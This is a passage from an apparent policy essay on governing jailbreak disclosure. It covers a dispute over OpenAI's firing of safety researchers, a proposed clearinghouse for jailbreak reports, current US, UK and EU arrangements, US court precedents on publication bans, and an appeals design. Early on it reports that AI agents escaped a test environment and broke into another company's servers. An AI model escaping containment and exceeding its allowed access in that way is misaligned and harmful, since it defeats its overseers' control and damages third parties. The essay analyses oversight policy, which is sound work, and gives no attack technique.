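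Developers also decide which of their employees may talk to outsiders. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The dispute was not about a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent group that OpenAI had asked to audit it.

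OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about the Astra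 model to the press and say they fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to fire people who mishandle secrets, and people who lose their jobs have a reason to give an explanation that flatters them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and decided the penalty, and it has published nothing that lets outsiders check its conclusion. Whoever is right, an employee who knows about an unfixed jailbreak may now be more afraid to discuss it with an independent tester. Developers could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what each employee may tell the auditors.

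### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to take over much of this work. Their proposed clearinghouse would accept reports year-round, after checking each finder's identity. It would grade the reports by a standard that the leading developers helped write, and outside specialists would check the most dangerous answers. It would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo.

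After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish and pay them from a fund that developers provide. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, where no single company can suppress a report forever.

The most serious objection is that a clearinghouse would store many working attacks in one place. A spy or criminal who broke in could get universal jailbreaks for every leading model at once. Something similar happened with software exploits in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the NSA. Within weeks, an attacker used one of them in WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals and many other organisations.

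The clearinghouse could limit the damage by storing the prompts on computers with no internet connection and deleting harmful answers once specialists had graded them. After a fix, it could keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts and leave the originals with the finder and developer. Prompts for open-weight models would still be a problem, because they may never stop working.

Telling everyone at once also makes a leak more likely. Suppose that ten companies and three government bodies receive the prompts, and that each has a 2% chance of leaking them before the fix. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. If the clearinghouse tested the models itself and sent the prompts only to the three companies that needed them, the chance would fall to about 6%. The others could hear about the jailbreak after the fix. But the clearinghouse would have to test quickly,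 and the first developer should start its repair in the meantime.

Funding is another difficulty, because if developers paid for the bounties and the staff, the clearinghouse might hesitate to give its biggest donor an embarrassing grade. Fixed contributions, set several years in advance, would help. Identity checks would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous, including some employees. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them, since a developer can test a prompt without knowing who wrote it.

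Developers may refuse to take part, especially after the Fable 5 order showed how a government might react to a report. They would probably be more willing if the government promised to test a reported jailbreak before restricting the model.

### What governments do now

The United States already has a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to set it up within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. It doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help the bank, but the order doesn't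 give it the job of getting the model fixed.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. The administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

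Extending Gold Eagle to jailbreaks might not be hard. CPO Magazine reports that it will use a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is home to the CERT Coordination Center, which already receives AI reports through FLARE-AI. But the Treasury would be a risky place to keep the prompts. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that in November someone gained access to some systems at the department's financial crime bureau. Nothing connects this to Gold Eagle, but a store of universal jailbreaks would be an attractive target. The government may also lack people with the right expertise. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a separate AI security project from which the cybersecurity agency CISA was absent.

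The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has more relevant experience. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test models before release for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It could confirm a jailbreak quickly and privately. But it belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 order, so it should not be the only body to judge whether such an order was justified.

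The UK's AI Security Institute has similar expertise but no power to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. This may make developers more willing to give it access. Its announcement about GPT-5.5, which included the result and the effort required but not the technique, is a good model for public notices. But the institute relies on developers for early access.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident generally involves actual harm, so a developer may not have to report a jailbreak that nobody has misused. But the Act also allows a panel of independent experts to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Gleave is on that panel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI tests released models for the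 AI Office. Europe therefore gives independent testers a way to reach a regulator, but the Act doesn't say when someone who finds a jailbreak should publish it.

No country can settle the matter alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when each nation follows its own rules, the unilateralist's curse recurs among nations, because the nation with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If one country lets someone who discovers a jailbreak post the prompt, people everywhere can read it.

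### What US courts might allow

An American who finds a jailbreak and has signed no agreement restricting publication has strong legal protection against being barred from publishing it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. To meet that burden for a jailbreak, the government would probably need convincing evidence of grave and immediate harm. Such evidence would be difficult to provide if the jailbreak only might help someone make a weapon someday.

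In 1979, The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff thought that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article under a law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article appeared that November. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional, and there seems to be no equivalent law for jailbreaks.

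A court might also treat a prompt partly as a tool. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine 2600 from posting a program that bypassed DVD copy protection. The judges accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the law could restrict what the program did. A jailbreak prompt, though written in ordinary language, also bypasses a protection, so the government could make a similar argument. But Congress had specifically banned such DVD tools. Judges would also probably be much less willing to stop a general description of a jailbreak than a working prompt.

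Contracts are easier to enforce than legal bans. A company can usually hold a bounty participant to a confidentiality agreement, and a clearinghouse could require finders to respect an embargo in return for payment and credit. A temporary agreement would give the public most of the protection of a ban, and finders would accept it voluntarily.

### Splitting the decision

| Decision | Who should make it | Who could review it |
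|---|---|---|
| Whether to report a jailbreak | The finder | Nobody, unless the finder has agreed to it |
| How to fix it | The developer | The clearinghouse, by retesting the model |
| How severe it is | The clearinghouse, with specialists | An appeal panel |
| When the prompts can come out | The clearinghouse, starting from a default date | An appeal panel |
| Whether the harmful answers are too dangerous to publish | Specialists in the field | An appeal panel, in private |
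| Whether to restrict the model | The government, after a test or for a few days pending one | A court |

The finder and developer would both lose some control under this arrangement. In return, the finder would get an end date that no company could extend by itself, and the developer would get fewer surprise posts and a grade from someone other than the finder.

Splitting the decision badly could give every reviewer a veto. Suppose that a developer has fixed a jailbreak, and that the developer, the clearinghouse, an outside specialist and a government tester each review the plan to publish the prompts. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting and a single objection blocks publication, they will block a harmless publication about 34% of the time. If blocking requires two objections, the figure falls to about 5%.

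Requiring two objections adds little risk in this example. If the publication is dangerous and each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing, the reviewers will wrongly allow it about 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% under the single veto. That added risk is worth accepting for most jailbreaks that have been fixed. For prompts that might still help someone make a biological weapon, even 0.4% may be too high, and a single objection from a specialist should be enough to delay publication. Before a jailbreak is fixed, the developer's objection should also be enough to delay publication, but only until the default date.

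These figures again assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If all four rely on the developer's tests, four approvals give little more assurance than one, so at least one reviewer needs to run the jailbreak on the repaired model.

### Who would hear appeals?

A clearinghouse could be too cautious or too close to the companies that fund it, so it would need an appeals process like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for developers' grades. A panel of three might be enough, with one member chosen by finders, one by developers, and a specialist acceptable to both. None should have worked on the original decision. The panel would read the prompts in private and have, say, 14 days to decide. The prompts would stay secret until then, but the finder could announce that an appeal was under way.

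Bostrom and colleagues warn that when several people could each act alone, a vote among only those people may be biased, because it leaves out others who could have acted but decided early on that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A panel chosen by active jailbreakers and AI companies would similarly leave out researchers who avoid jailbreaking because they think it is too dangerous, as well as everyone who might suffer from an attack. The specialist's seat could therefore go to someone from public health or critical infrastructure. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for denying a vote to anyone who intends to ignore the result, which would exclude a finder who plans to publish regardless of the panel's decision.

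Appeals against the government's decisions should go to a court. The June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the letter that ended the Fable 5 controls gave Anthropic no right to a hearing if the government reimposes them. A judge could read a jailbreak report in private and appoint an expert to repeat the test, but a developer whose model has gone offline can't wait a year for a ruling. Congress could require the government to defend any emergency restriction before a judge within a week and present the test results, or let it lapse.
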